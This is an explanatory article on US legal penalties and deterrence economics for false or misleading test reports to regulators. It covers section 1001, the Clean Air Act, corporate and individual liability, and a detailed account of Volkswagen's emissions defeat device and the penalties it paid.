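# Civil and criminal penalties for misreporting test results to regulators

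## What counts as misreporting and which penalties exist

Misreporting to a regulator means giving it test results that are false, or that mislead because of what they leave out. Regulators of cars, drugs and now advanced AI models rely heavily on tests that makers run and report themselves. Under self-certification, the simplest form of this arrangement, the maker tests its own product and declares to the regulator that it meets the rules. A wrong declaration can go unnoticed outside the company for years, so legislators have attached penalties to misreporting. Some fall on the company and some on the people who wrote, ordered or signed the report.

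Regulators accept makers' tests mostly for practical reasons. The maker has the prototypes, engineers and test benches, and it pays for the testing. An agency that repeated every test would need laboratories on the scale of the industry it oversees. A carmaker measures the emissions of a new engine and sends the figures to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which checks only some of them. A drug company runs and pays for the clinical trials of its own drug, and reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decide on approval largely from the data it submits. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models, tests whether a new model could, for example, help someone mount a cyberattack, and describes the results in an evaluation report. A few recent statutes penalise false evaluation reports.

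Under an EPA rule for engines and equipment, reprinted by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, manufacturers must run tests, normally keep the required records for eight years, and take responsibility for every statement in their applications, including those they give someone else to submit.

### Four ways to report the same wrong number

Suppose the legal limit for a pollutant is 100 milligrams per kilometre, and a carmaker's laboratory reports an average of 92 for a new engine that actually emits more than 100. This misleading result can come about in at least four ways, which the law treats differently depending on what the people involved knew or intended.

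A misreported result may be an honest error, such as when a gas analyser has a fault that no routine check would have caught. If the cars exceed the emissions limit, the company may still owe a penalty or have to recall them, because civil liability in US environmental law is strict. It arises simply through the existence of the violation, according to J. J. Keller (2024), which repeats EPA's wording. No individual has committed a false-statement offence, because that crime requires knowingly making a materially false statement to a government body, and nobody knew of the fault.

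A report can also be careless, as when a supervisor signs it without checking and the analyser's calibration lapsed two months earlier. Lawyers call this negligence, a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take. Some environmental statutes make negligent violations criminal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Federal Pollution Control Laws*, but the false-statement offences described below require knowledge, so they don't cover a supervisor who was merely careless. The company can still face civil penalties.

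If the supervisor had heard that the analyser was drifting and deliberately didn't ask about it, that is closer to recklessness or deliberate avoidance of the truth. The Justice Department's *Knowingly and Willfully*, an archived page of guidance for prosecutors, states that either can satisfy the knowledge requirement. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine in US food and drug law, a court can convict a manager who had the authority to prevent a violation, even without proof that the manager knew of it.

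A selective report can mislead even when every number in it is genuine. For example, a laboratory might run ten tests, of which six come in under the limit, averaging 92, and four come in over it, averaging 115. All ten average about 101, but the laboratory reports only the six. Whether anyone is guilty depends on why the other four were left out. If the engineer dropped them because she sincerely thought the engine had not warmed up, she made a choice of method, perhaps a poor one. If she dropped them because they failed, she meant to mislead, and she, the company and any manager who told her to do it may all be liable.

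The remaining case is an invented result, such as a 92 reported for a test that nobody ran. This is the clearest form of falsification, or knowing misreporting, because whoever invents a result must know it is false. The engineer who invented it is liable, and so is anyone who ordered it or used it knowing it was invented. The company is normally liable too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024), a US corporation is liable for crimes its employees commit within the scope of their authority and at least partly for its benefit. In 2017, Volkswagen pleaded guilty to lying to regulators (Justice Department, *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions*, 2017).

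### The general offence: section 1001

The broadest US false-statement offence is section 1001 of title 18 of the United States Code. It applies whether or not the speaker took an oath.

Liability requires a statement or something the law treats as equivalent. *18 U.S. Code § 1001* covers three kinds of conduct: concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", making a false, fictitious or fraudulent statement, and using a document that one knows to contain such a statement. A laboratory report and its attached certificate would fall under the second and third.

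The statement must be false, and the accused must have understood what the regulator was asking. Because of the second requirement, a reply to a fundamentally ambiguous question cannot support a conviction.

The false statement must be material, which means capable of influencing the decision of the body that receives it. The regulator need not have believed it, and the Congressional Research Service notes that courts have upheld materiality even where the official knew the statement was false. Reporting 92 instead of 101 is material when the limit is 100, but a wrong street address for the laboratory almost certainly is not. ArentFox Schiff's *Third Circuit Distinguishes "Bad Acts" From "Crimes" In Reversing False Statements Conviction* describes a case in which an appeals court overturned a conviction because the government had not proved materiality. Correcting the report later gives no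 automatic protection, although a very prompt correction may weaken the proof that the original could have influenced anyone.

The accused must have acted "knowingly and willfully". Acting knowingly means knowing that the statement was false, or choosing not to know. The Justice Department's archived guidance equates acting wilfully with acting deliberately and adds that the accused need not have known of the criminal statute. Athey, Farhat and Melzer report in *DOJ Shifts Stance On False Statements Prosecutions* that the department later took a position more favourable to defendants, under which prosecutors must show that the accused knew the statement was unlawful. The Congressional Research Service also gives this as the current rule. The accused must have known in some general sense that he was breaking the law, but need not have known the specific statute.

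Finally, the matter must lie within federal jurisdiction, meaning that a federal body has authority over it. The accused need not know this. In *United States v. Yermian*, as LawShelf summarises it, a man lied on a security questionnaire that he gave to his employer. The Supreme Court held that it did not matter whether he knew the form would go to the government. An outside laboratory that sends invented figures to a carmaker is in a similar position. Several courts have applied the offence to lies told to state, local or private bodies on matters involving federal funds or rules, though one appeals court has refused to do so for a private company working under a federal contract.

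The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or eight where the matter involves terrorism or certain sexual offences. The maximum fine is $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organisation, or twice the gain or loss from the offence if that is greater. A large company that gained $300 million from a lie could therefore be fined up to $600 million. Within these limits, federal sentencing guidelines recommend longer prison terms as the financial loss grows, in steps that start above $6,500 and end above $550 million.

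### The Clean Air Act's own version

Many regulatory statutes contain their own, narrower offence. EPA's *Criminal Provisions of the Clean Air Act* describes the one for emissions documents, which differs from section 1001 in three ways. The maximum sentence is two years, doubled on a repeat conviction. The person must act "knowingly", which for environmental crimes generally means being aware of the facts that make up the violation, and the statute does not mention wilfulness. It also expressly makes it an offence to knowingly leave material information out of a document that the Act requires. EPA (2021) warned the refinery operator Limetree Bay about such omissions when it requested information from the company. A separate offence, also with a two-year maximum, covers tampering with a monitoring device or method.

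The milder statute is in one way more useful to a prosecutor because its wording clearly covers the laboratory that reported six runs out of ten, provided that the four missing runs were material and the engineer acted knowingly. The same case is much harder to prosecute under section 1001.

### Why omissions and choices of method are harder to prosecute

Omissions are harder to prosecute because the report may contain no false statement. Prosecutors can charge an omission under the concealment clause of section 1001, but courts have required proof of a legal duty to disclose the missing fact. That duty usually comes from a statute or regulation that calls for specific information. If no rule required the laboratory to list every run, leaving some out may not be a crime.

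In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court read the word "false" strictly in a neighbouring statute, section 1014 of title 18. It held unanimously that the section does not cover statements that are misleading but true. One example from the argument was a doctor who tells a patient that he has done a hundred of these surgeries, without mentioning that 99 of the patients died. Patrick Thompson had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans. Prosecutors charged him under section 1014 because, after the bank failed, he told a loan servicer for the federal deposit insurer that he had borrowed $110,000, the size of the first loan.

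It is not clear how far this applies to section 1001, which also covers concealment and "fraudulent" statements, neither of which was at issue in the case. But a lawyer defending a selective test report would surely cite the case.

Regulators can guard against misleading but literally true answers by asking more precise questions. Thompson conceded that his answer would have been false if someone had asked him whether he borrowed $269,000, the balance on his invoice. In *Bronston v. United States*, an older perjury case, a lawyer asked a witness whether he had ever had Swiss bank accounts, and the witness replied, truthfully, that his company had once had one. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction and left the remedy to the "questioner's acuity". A form with the instruction "list every run, including aborted ones" creates a duty to disclose those runs, so leaving one out makes the answer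 false.

Reasonable people may also disagree about which method a rule requires. For example, a test procedure might tell laboratories to exclude runs on a cold engine without defining "cold". In *United States v. Harra* (2021, Justia), executives of the bank Wilmington Trust had left certain loans out of the "past due" figures they reported to regulators, and argued that a reasonable reading of the instructions allowed this. The appeals court reversed their convictions in part. It held that when a reporting requirement is ambiguous, the government must prove either that its own reading is the only objectively reasonable one or that the statement was also false under the defendant's reading.

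For the laboratory, this means prosecutors would have to show that no reasonable engineer could have called those four runs cold, or that the report was false even if they were. An email in which the engineer admits to discarding failures would help prove her intent, but it would not by itself make the report false. An invented result raises none of these questions, because there was no test and no reading of any procedure produces the number. This difference between omitting and inventing results matters for fields where test methods are still unsettled, since almost any omission there can pass for a choice of method.

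### Civil and criminal proceedings

A misreported test result can lead to civil proceedings, criminal proceedings or both. Only government prosecutors bring federal criminal cases. In civil environmental cases, the Justice Department sues on EPA's behalf, state attorneys general sue under state authority, and citizens may sometimes sue on their own, as the advocacy group PEER describes. Citizens must first show a concrete injury traceable to the violation. Agencies can also impose some penalties without going to court.

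Under the False Claims Act, a federal civil statute, anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money owes up to three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. The Act also lets a private person, often an employee, sue in the government's name and keep a share of the recovery. Judge Wilkinson's opinion in *United States ex rel Sheldon v Allergan Sales LLC* (2022) deals with one such suit, in which Troy Sheldon accused his employer, Forest Laboratories, of misreporting drug prices to Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Expert judgement causes difficulty under this Act too. WLF (2020), a commentary from the Washington Legal Foundation, reports that one appeals court refused to treat an honest and reasonable medical opinion as false merely because another expert disagreed, and that two others rejected that approach.

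According to Ballotpedia's *Enforcement at the EPA*, the plaintiff in a civil case has to show that a violation is more likely than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A civil defendant who loses may have to pay money and correct the violation, while a convicted criminal defendant may go to prison and may also face exclusions under other laws.

These differences tilt the system towards fines paid by companies rather than individuals. A strict-liability civil case requires little more than proof that the cars exceeded the limit. Holding someone personally liable for a false statement requires proof of what that person knew, which is harder in a large firm because the technician who ran the tests, the analyst who averaged the results and the executive who signed may each have known only a part.

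### The sanctions

Regulators, prosecutors and courts can draw on the following, though no single statute offers all of them:

- A fine for each violation, each day or each unit sold. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises statutes, gives $25,000 a day as the basic civil maximum in the Clean Air Act, before adjustment for inflation. How the law counts violations can matter more than the amount: at $25,000 a car, 10,000 cars come to $250 million.
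- Repayment of gains. The company gives up the profit that the violation brought, so that it does not come out ahead after paying the fine.
- Prison, which only a person can serve. A company can sometimes reimburse a manager's fine or legal costs (indemnification), but it has no way to take over a sentence.
- Debarment, an order that bars a person or firm from taking part in applications to a regulator. In FDA's *Premchand Girdhari; Denial of Hearing; Final Debarment Order* (2000) the agency permanently excluded the former president of an animal-drug company who had pleaded guilty to two felonies, one of them a false statement to FDA under section 1001.
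- Withdrawal of approval. The product leaves the market, which may cost the company far more than any fine, and may also hurt patients or customers who depend on it.
- A court-appointed monitor, an outsider who spends a period of years checking the company's conduct from inside and reports on whether it has changed its practices.

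## Theory: when a penalty deters lying and makes a report believable

A legal penalty deters lying in a test report only if the people preparing it expect to lose more from a lie than they gain. Economists write this condition as an inequality, and a second short calculation shows how far a regulator can then trust a favourable report. Most of the disagreement is about whom to penalise, because a company and its managers rarely gain or lose the same amounts.

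### Becker's condition

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if the utility he expects from it (roughly, how much he values the likely outcome) exceeds what he could get by using his time and resources in other ways. Write G for the gain from a false report, F for the penalty in money terms and p for the probability that the authorities detect and punish the lie. The liar's expected utility is

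p × U(G − F) + (1 − p) × U(G).

For someone who is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares only about the average result, this reduces to G − pF. Lying therefore doesn't pay when

G < p × F.

Suppose a company can earn an extra $100 million by reporting that a product passed a test it failed, and the chance of detection and punishment is 0.1. The penalty must then exceed $1 billion to deter the lie. A $500 million fine has an expected cost of only $50 million, so the company would still gain $50 million on average by lying. If the chance of detection and punishment doubled to 0.2, the same fine would be enough to cancel the gain.

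F is everything the company loses if it is caught, including the fine, recall costs and lost customers. If the regulator takes back the $100 million, another $900 million in losses brings F to the same $1 billion.

Under this formula, a regulator can trade p against F. A tenfold penalty at a tenth of the probability deters a risk-neutral company equally well and lets the state spend less on inspectors. Becker concluded that a government facing only risk-neutral offenders would do best to push p towards zero and raise the penalty to match. He also noted that people with judicial experience commonly think the certainty of punishment matters more than its size, which in his framework implies that offenders like risk. Whether that holds for companies is an empirical question. A more basic objection to rare, enormous penalties is that the company may be unable to pay them.

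### When the required penalty is out of reach

Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, described a "deterrence trap", in which the fine needed to deter a corporation is more than it can pay. He imagined a corporation worth $10 million that could gain $1 million from a crime. If the chance of being caught were 8%, the fine would have to be $12.5 million to deter it. Courts cannot threaten a corporation with prison, as they can a person who has no money.

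If a court can collect at most W, a fine can deter lying only if the chance of detection, p, is greater than G/W, where G is the gain from the lie. Suppose the company that would gain $100 million by lying has $600 million in assets. At p = 0.1, the largest fine it could pay has an expected cost of $60 million, so no fine would deter it unless the chance of detection rose above one in six. Raising the nominal maximum fine from $1 billion to $10 billion would not change this, because the court could still collect only $600 million.

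A statutory cap limits the penalty in the same way, even for a company that could afford to pay more. The federal maximum fine is twice the gain or loss. If a lie gains a company $100 million and causes an equal loss, the maximum is $200 million, and a 10 percent chance of punishment makes the expected cost $20 million. A fine of twice the gain deters only if the authorities punish more than half of all lies. In practice, the total penalty may be much higher, because prosecutors can bring several charges, losses can exceed gains, and civil penalties are added to criminal fines. A cap fixed in dollars, as in some recent AI statutes, deters less as the gain grows.

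Coffee thought p could easily be under 10% for safety and environmental violations. A safety violation can stay inside one company and often involves questions of judgement that employees can rationalise, whereas a price-fixing conspiracy needs accomplices in several companies and leaves a trail of parallel prices. Even after discovery, prosecutors may struggle to prove intent. The gains can also be very large. One of his examples is a drug maker that saves the whole market for a popular drug by suppressing evidence of a side effect. His 10% was a guess, though a plausible one. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, cite an estimate by Dyck, Morse and Zingales that about a third of frauds at large listed companies ever come to light. At that rate, the penalty would have to exceed three times the gain, and be higher still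 if some detected frauds go unpunished.

Judges and prosecutors may also avoid heavy fines even when a company could pay them, because the fines hurt shareholders, employees and customers, most of whom had nothing to do with the lie. Coffee called this the "overspill" problem and expected judges to refuse to impose such fines.

### From deterrence to belief

A regulator who receives a favourable report needs to know how likely the product is to be unsafe anyway. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, provides the answer once the regulator knows how often makers lie.

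Suppose that 20% of products of some type are unsafe, that every maker knows the truth about its own product, and that makers of safe products always report them as safe. Let q be the share of unsafe makers who lie. The probability that a product is unsafe, given a "safe" report, is then

0.2q / (0.2q + 0.8).

The table applies this to 1,000 products, of which 200 are unsafe.

| Unsafe makers who lie | "Safe" reports received | Unsafe products among them | Chance that a "safe" report is false |
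|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Half | 900 | 100 | 11.1% |
| One in ten | 820 | 20 | 2.4% |
| None | 800 | 0 | 0% |

If every unsafe maker lies, the report is worthless, and a regulator who put the risk at 20% before reading it should still put it at 20% afterwards. If only one in ten unsafe makers lies, the risk falls to about 2.4%.

A penalty lowers q by deterring the unsafe makers who would gain less from lying than the penalty they expect. If unsafe makers' gains are spread evenly between zero and $200 million, an expected penalty of $100 million equals the average gain but deters only half of them. The half with the most to gain still lie, so a "safe" report leaves a risk of 11.1%. Reducing the share who lie to one in ten requires an expected penalty of $180 million, which at p = 0.1 means an actual penalty of $1.8 billion.

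Under the same penalty, a report of safety is also less believable in an industry where unsafe products are more common. If half of all products were unsafe and one in ten makers of unsafe products lied, a product reported as safe would have a 9.1% chance of being unsafe.

The largest omission in this calculation is that some makers don't know their products are unsafe. Suppose the makers of 50 of the 200 unsafe products believe them safe because their tests missed the fault. These makers will report "safe" whatever the penalty for lying. If one in ten of the other 150 lies, the regulator receives 865 "safe" reports, 65 of them wrong, and the risk is 7.5%. Even if nobody lied, the risk would be 5.9%, and only better tests could lower it further.

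Heavy penalties for knowing falsehood can add to this ignorance, because a company that fears what a test might show can decide not to run it. The rule on deliberately avoiding the truth does not cover a company that never had a specific suspicion. Requiring specific tests addresses this more directly. Punishing honest mistakes as severely as lies may lead makers of safe products to hedge every statement or report trivial doubts as possible dangers, so the regulator learns less from a warning. The calculation also treats products as either safe or unsafe, which leaves out selective reports that contain only true numbers.

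### The case for punishing people

Becker's condition treats the company as a single decision-maker. Suppose instead that the decision belongs to a manager who owns 0.1% of the company's shares and will receive a $2 million bonus if the product launches on time. If the corporate penalty is exactly $1 billion and p = 0.1, the company's expected penalty equals the $100 million it gains from the lie. The manager's shares likewise gain $100,000 from the lie and lose an expected $100,000 from the penalty, but he also gets the bonus, so he does better by lying. If he expects to have sold his shares by the time anyone finds out, the corporate penalty deters him even less.

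A personal penalty will deter this manager only if it is equivalent to more than $2 million divided by his chance of suffering it. If prosecutors convicted him every time they caught the company, that chance would be 10% and the penalty would have to exceed $20 million. But they have to prove what he knew. If they manage this in one case out of five, his chance falls to 2% and the penalty must be equivalent to more than $100 million. Few managers could pay that, but some might regard several years in prison as equally bad. Becker pointed out that people who could earn more outside prison lose more from a given sentence.

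Polinsky and Shavell (1993) argue in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* that a company has only weak ways to punish its employees, including managers. An employee who is dismissed can find another job, and a company that sues him has to locate his assets. The state can threaten to jail him if he doesn't pay a criminal fine, which gives him a strong reason to spend his savings and borrow from relatives to pay it.

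In their numerical example, an employee's carelessness can cause an accident costing $500,000. The probability of an accident is 4% if he takes no care and 1% if he does, and taking care costs him $2,000. Care is worth its cost to society because it reduces the expected harm from $20,000 to $5,000. The employee will work only if he expects at least $30,000 after the cost of care. The harshest penalty the company can impose after an accident is to withhold his wage.

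If the company offers a wage of $32,323, a careful employee expects $30,000 net, but a careless one expects $31,030, so the employee takes no care. If the state adds a $100,000 fine for any employee who causes an accident, the company has to raise the wage to $33,333 to compensate for the risk. A careful employee still expects $30,000, but a careless one now expects only $28,000, so the employee takes care. The company's total cost per employee falls from $50,000 to $38,000, even though it pays the higher wage and remains liable for the full harm.

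Polinsky and Shavell would go further and subtract the employee's fine from the company's liability, leaving $400,000. Otherwise the company pays for part of the harm twice, directly and through higher wages, and its product becomes too expensive. Where fines are still too small, they would use prison if the cost of prison to society is low enough. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992), who studied environmental damage, likewise treated prison as a second-best measure where an employee's limited assets or a statutory limit keeps fines too low.

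The result depends on the example's assumption that the company pays for all the harm, and so wants careful employees but cannot motivate them well enough. That fits the case of a manager who falsifies test results to protect his bonus and exposes the company to ruin. It fits badly when the company expects to profit from the lie, because the company then has a reason to cancel the effect of the fine.

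### Why companies should stay liable

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, separated the question of how to divide liability between a company and its agents from the question of how to structure the company's share. Few economists would abolish corporate liability. A company that pays for the harm it causes has to include that cost in its prices, whether or not anyone can identify the guilty employee, and it has a reason to supervise its staff. Coffee argued for pursuing the company and individuals together, partly because prosecutors can use the same evidence against both and each defendant can win a lighter sentence by testifying against the others.

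A badly designed corporate penalty can discourage a company from looking for falsification. Jennifer Arlen described this problem in a 1994 article, *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*. Internal monitoring prevents some offences, but it also produces evidence of the others, which makes the authorities more likely to find them.

In a hypothetical example, a company pays a $100 million fine for each falsified report that the regulator discovers. Without an internal audit, ten falsifications occur and the regulator discovers one on average, so the expected fine is $100 million. An audit would reduce the number of falsifications to six, but its records would raise the chance of discovering each one from 10% to 30%. The regulator would then discover 1.8 on average, and the expected fine would be $180 million. The company therefore saves money by not auditing, even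 though an audit would prevent four false reports. If the law reduced the fine to $40 million per case for companies that audit and report what they find, the expected fine with an audit would be $72 million, and the company would run any audit that cost less than $28 million.

Penalties that destroy a company create a different problem. The usual example is Arthur Andersen, a large accounting firm convicted in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying documents related to its client Enron. The firm collapsed and 28,000 people in the United States lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. *Corporate Crime and Deterrence* (Hamdani and Klement, 2008) argued that the threat of such a collapse can weaken monitoring in organisations too large to eliminate misconduct. If one offence is enough to end the firm, and some employee will probably commit one anyway, additional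 supervision does little to protect the firm.

Suppose a company employs 100 test engineers, and each independently has a 5% chance of falsifying a result and getting caught. The chance of at least one case is 99.4%. If good supervision reduces each engineer's chance to 2%, the expected number of cases falls from five to two, but the chance of at least one falls only to 86.7%. Supervision therefore cuts the company's expected fines by 60% if it is fined for each case, but cuts its risk of closure by less than 13 percentage points if it is closed after the first case.

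Hamdani and Klement concluded that purely financial penalties often deter better, and that prosecutors should seek to convict the company only where wrongdoing is pervasive. They extended the warning to any harsh sanction that the authorities can impose only once. Losing a licence or being excluded from government contracts can destroy a firm, and debarment can destroy one that depends on approvals. Their argument is weaker for a small company whose directors can see every test, because supervision there might remove nearly all the risk.

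Discounts for companies that monitor themselves can also increase the harm from misconduct. Admati and colleagues built a mathematical model of a company that profits from misconduct and chooses how much to engage in. In one version, the authorities have a 40% chance of detecting the misconduct in each period, and the fine takes two-thirds of the profits from it. They offer a discount of up to 40% to a company that adopts a compliance programme raising the chance of detection. The company chooses a programme that raises the chance to 60% and earns the maximum discount. The misconduct then lasts 1.7 periods on average instead of 2.5. But it has also become more profitable, so the company devotes almost three times as much of its resources to it. Expected harm rises from 7.1 to 8.7 in the model's units. A compulsory programme with the same chance of detection and no discount would have lowered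 it to 5.1.

With a lower fine, equal to a third of the profits, the discount does reduce harm, from 13.1 to 10.9, though a compulsory programme would reduce it to 9.4. Admati and colleagues also show that if the opportunity for misconduct lasts only one period, a discount never reduces harm and may increase it, because there is no continuing misconduct for earlier detection to stop. The harm from a falsified application for approval continues for as long as the product is on sale, so the version of the model with many periods probably fits it better, even though the application may look like a single opportunity.

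The audit example and this model lead to opposite recommendations because they assume different kinds of company. In the audit example, employees falsify results and the audit stops some of them. In this model, misconduct is company policy, and the programme affects only how soon it ends. A regulator choosing between discounts and compulsory monitoring usually doesn't know which kind of company it faces. Compulsory monitoring with no discount works in both cases, if the regulator can check that the monitoring is real.

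### Indemnification, insurance and pay

The strongest objection to personal fines is that the company may pay them. In a paper revised in May 2026, Admati and colleagues examined how shareholders would respond if misconduct remained profitable. In their model, a manager divides the company's resources between a beneficial and a harmful activity and receives a share of total profits. In their main numerical example, with no fines, the best contract for shareholders gives the manager 0.4% of profits, and he puts 36% of the company's resources into the harmful activity.

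A fine on the company equal to about 13% of the profits from misconduct would reduce the harmful activity to 26% if the manager's contract stayed the same. But the fine also makes his share of profits less valuable, so he works less overall. Shareholders respond by raising his share to 0.42%, and the harmful activity rises to 30%, which is still below its level without the fine.

A fine on the manager himself is harder to offset by giving him more shares. If the fine were twice his normal pay, shareholders would have to raise his stake from 0.4% to almost 9.3% to restore his original incentives, because the fine stays the same size however small his share of the extra profit is. That larger stake applies to all the company's profits and costs shareholders about eleven times the fine. If shareholders could respond only by changing his pay, personal fines would be a powerful deterrent.

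It is cheaper for shareholders to cover the manager's fine, either through indemnification or through directors' and officers' insurance. A fine large enough to frighten a person is a small expense for a large company, and once it is covered, the manager behaves as if there were no fine.

Whether a fine deters an employee depends on when the company compensates him for it. In the example from Polinsky and Shavell, the company also pays its employee a higher wage to compensate for the risk of a fine. The fine still works, because an employee who causes an accident loses $100,000 of his own money. If the company reimbursed him afterwards, he would go back to taking no care. A company that pays for all the harm has no reason to reimburse him, but one that profits from misconduct does.

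American law limits such payments only weakly. According to Admati and colleagues, Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, requires coverage to exclude deliberate crime, deliberate fraud and knowing violations of law. But the exclusion applies only after a final judgment that can no longer be appealed, and few cases get that far, so a manager who settles can keep his coverage.

Fairfax (2011), in *On the Sufficiency of Corporate Regulation*, drew on a study by Bernard Black and others to show how rarely directors pay from their own pockets. Over 25 years of securities cases, the study found none in which a court held an outside director (one who isn't also an executive) liable at trial, and only twelve, including Enron and WorldCom, in which outside directors paid damages under a settlement. Insurance and indemnification protect directors, and state laws also let companies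 release them from liability for carelessness. These figures cast doubt on proposals to rely on individual liability under company law alone, but they cover only civil damages paid by outside directors, not criminal fines paid by executives.

Prison is harder for a company to offset, but it can still pay for an expensive defence, coordinate that defence with its own, or raise pay in advance to compensate for the risk. It can sometimes also pay to settle the case, as Volkswagen did with criminal charges against two executives. Admati and colleagues still think that criminal liability for corporate leaders may be the most powerful deterrent, though they acknowledge that prosecutors have often been reluctant to bring such cases and have often lost them.

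One reason to keep some indemnification is that prosecutors and plaintiffs sometimes pursue innocent people. A manager who had to bear that risk alone might refuse the job or demand much higher pay. *Incentives for Corporate Misconduct, Executive Salaries, and Voluntary Compliance Programs*, a summary of the model by CDDRL, a Stanford research centre, favours limits on indemnification and insurance. One possible limit would let a company advance a manager's legal costs but forbid it to reimburse a penalty for falsification, including one agreed in a settlement.

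The model is an argument about incentives and cannot be used to estimate how many boards behave this way. It has a single manager and illustrative numbers, and it assumes that fines are too low to make misconduct unprofitable. Shareholders with imperfect information would probably not adjust pay so precisely. Reimbursing a fine takes much less calculation, so that part of the argument is more convincing than the part about share contracts.

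### Condemnation as a deterrent

Many people would not falsify a safety test even if they were certain to get away with it. One can add this to Becker's condition by writing M for the guilt or shame that a person expects to feel, so that lying doesn't pay when

G < p × F + M.

M isn't multiplied by p, because a manager feels guilty whether or not the lie is detected. A manager with a large enough M would turn down the $2 million bonus even if there were no penalty. Admati and colleagues concede that such scruples reduce misconduct, but argue that a company interested only in profit could pay managers more to overcome them, or avoid hiring people who have them.

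Arlen and Kornhauser (2023), in *Battle for Our Souls*, gave these motives a larger role. People want to see themselves, and be seen, as ethical, so a criminal law can deter by condemning conduct as well as by punishing it. But people make most decisions quickly and intuitively, and they easily find excuses when they do. Someone tempted by a profitable violation can usually commit it without guilt, unless the legal prohibition is prominent in his mind when he chooses and outweighs the competing justifications.

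People can find many ways to justify false reporting. An engineer who leaves four failing test runs out of a report can tell herself that the engine was cold, that her manager will check the report, and that nobody she knows will breathe the exhaust. Her company influences how persuasive she finds these excuses by setting her deadlines and targets, deciding what she learns about the law, and disciplining or promoting colleagues who cut corners.

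For this reason, Arlen and Kornhauser defend corporate liability on psychological grounds. A company that profits from misconduct won't pay to create a workplace where employees take the law seriously, so the penalty must remove the profit. They also insist on personal liability, with a substantial chance of conviction and sanctions large enough that the individual doesn't gain from the crime. Without it, they argue, self-interest will often override the law's message. Since prosecutors usually need the company's evidence to convict its employees, corporate penalties should be lower for companies that report misconduct and cooperate fully. Admati and colleagues distrust such discounts. Arlen and Kornhauser would address this concern by requiring that the company still expect no profit from the misconduct overall.

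## What Volkswagen and other engine makers paid

In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties for selling diesel cars that met emission limits only during official tests. The criminal portion was the largest US criminal fine ever for a carmaker, according to *6 VW Execs Indicted* (Reuters, in Fortune, 2017). Other engine makers were misreporting emissions in the same years, and at least one continued after Volkswagen was caught, so the case provides a rough check on whether a very large corporate penalty deters other companies.

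### What Volkswagen certified

A manufacturer needs a certificate of conformity from EPA to sell a new car in the United States, and must apply for one for each model year and each group of similar vehicles. Volkswagen admitted the details of its applications in a statement of facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*. An authorised representative had to sign each application, which included the results of the official emissions tests. The application also had to describe and justify every device or software function that could change how the emission controls worked. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator, issued separate approvals.

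The cars passed the tests, but Volkswagen falsely claimed that they complied with the law and did not disclose the software that made them pass. This makes the case closer to the laboratory that reported six runs out of ten than to the one that invented a number. But Volkswagen could not argue that the procedure was unclear, because the rules required it to disclose such software, and EPA would have refused the certificates if it had.

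Volkswagen's software was a defeat device, which reduces a vehicle's emission controls outside the official test. In that test, the car runs on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds. The software detected the pattern and switched the controls fully on. On the road it cut them back, and emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx) rose to as much as 35 times the US standard. In the larger 3.0-litre engines, which Audi developed, the software injected less of the urea solution that removes NOx, so the cars could have a smaller tank and go longer between services. A later version also checked the steering wheel, which nobody turns during the test.

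Volkswagen's engineers began work on the software in 2006, after their supervisors realised that they could not design a diesel engine that met the stricter US limits and still attracted enough buyers. Some engineers objected. In November 2006 they explained the software to a head of engine development, who decided to keep it and told them, in substance, not to get caught. In 2012, exhaust parts began to fail, and engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road. They explained this to two supervisors, who each told them to destroy the document they had used. Volkswagen then improved the software, installed the new version in customers' cars during maintenance, and told regulators that the update was meant to make the cars better.

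### How outside measurements exposed it

In March 2014, Volkswagen employees learned of a study by West Virginia University for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. The researchers had measured emissions from three diesel cars on the road. The two Volkswagens emitted NOx at up to about 40 times the limit that applied in the test. The study did not identify the cause. CARB, working with EPA, asked Volkswagen to explain the discrepancy, followed up with increasingly specific questions, and ran further tests of its own.

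Volkswagen set up a task force to prepare its answers. In April 2014, members of the task force gave a supervisor a presentation that included the potential cost of discovery and the possible fines per vehicle. Supervisors still chose to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. The condition for deterrence in the previous section applies to someone deciding whether to lie for the first time. If a company has already lied, a heavier penalty also makes the consequences of confessing worse, which can give the company a reason to keep lying unless confessing earns a large reduction.

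For more than a year, employees gave CARB false explanations, including driving patterns and technical faults. In March 2015, Audi staff told CARB that the 3.0-litre engines did not have the same problem, and CARB approved the 2016 models the next day. Regulators then threatened not to certify Volkswagen's other 2016 diesels. Supervisors approved a script that continued the concealment for a meeting with CARB on 19 August 2015, but one employee ignored it and told the officials that some cars controlled emissions differently on test rollers than on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted using the defeat device on 3 September, and EPA made the violation public on 18 September.

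Even after that, Volkswagen publicly denied on 2 November that its 3.0-litre engines contained forbidden software. Audi conceded on 19 November that they did. The threat to withhold approval of next year's cars seems to have influenced the company more than the prospect of fines, though the first admission came only because one employee disobeyed instructions.

### The three felony counts

The first count was conspiracy to obstruct EPA's work by dishonest means, to defraud customers, and to break the Clean Air Act's rule against false statements and material omissions. It covered the false certifications and the misleading answers of 2014 and 2015. The third count was importing goods by false statements, because Volkswagen had told customs officials, on a label fixed to each engine, that the vehicle met US rules. Prosecutors did not use section 1001, the general false-statement offence, although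 the lies to EPA seem to fit it.

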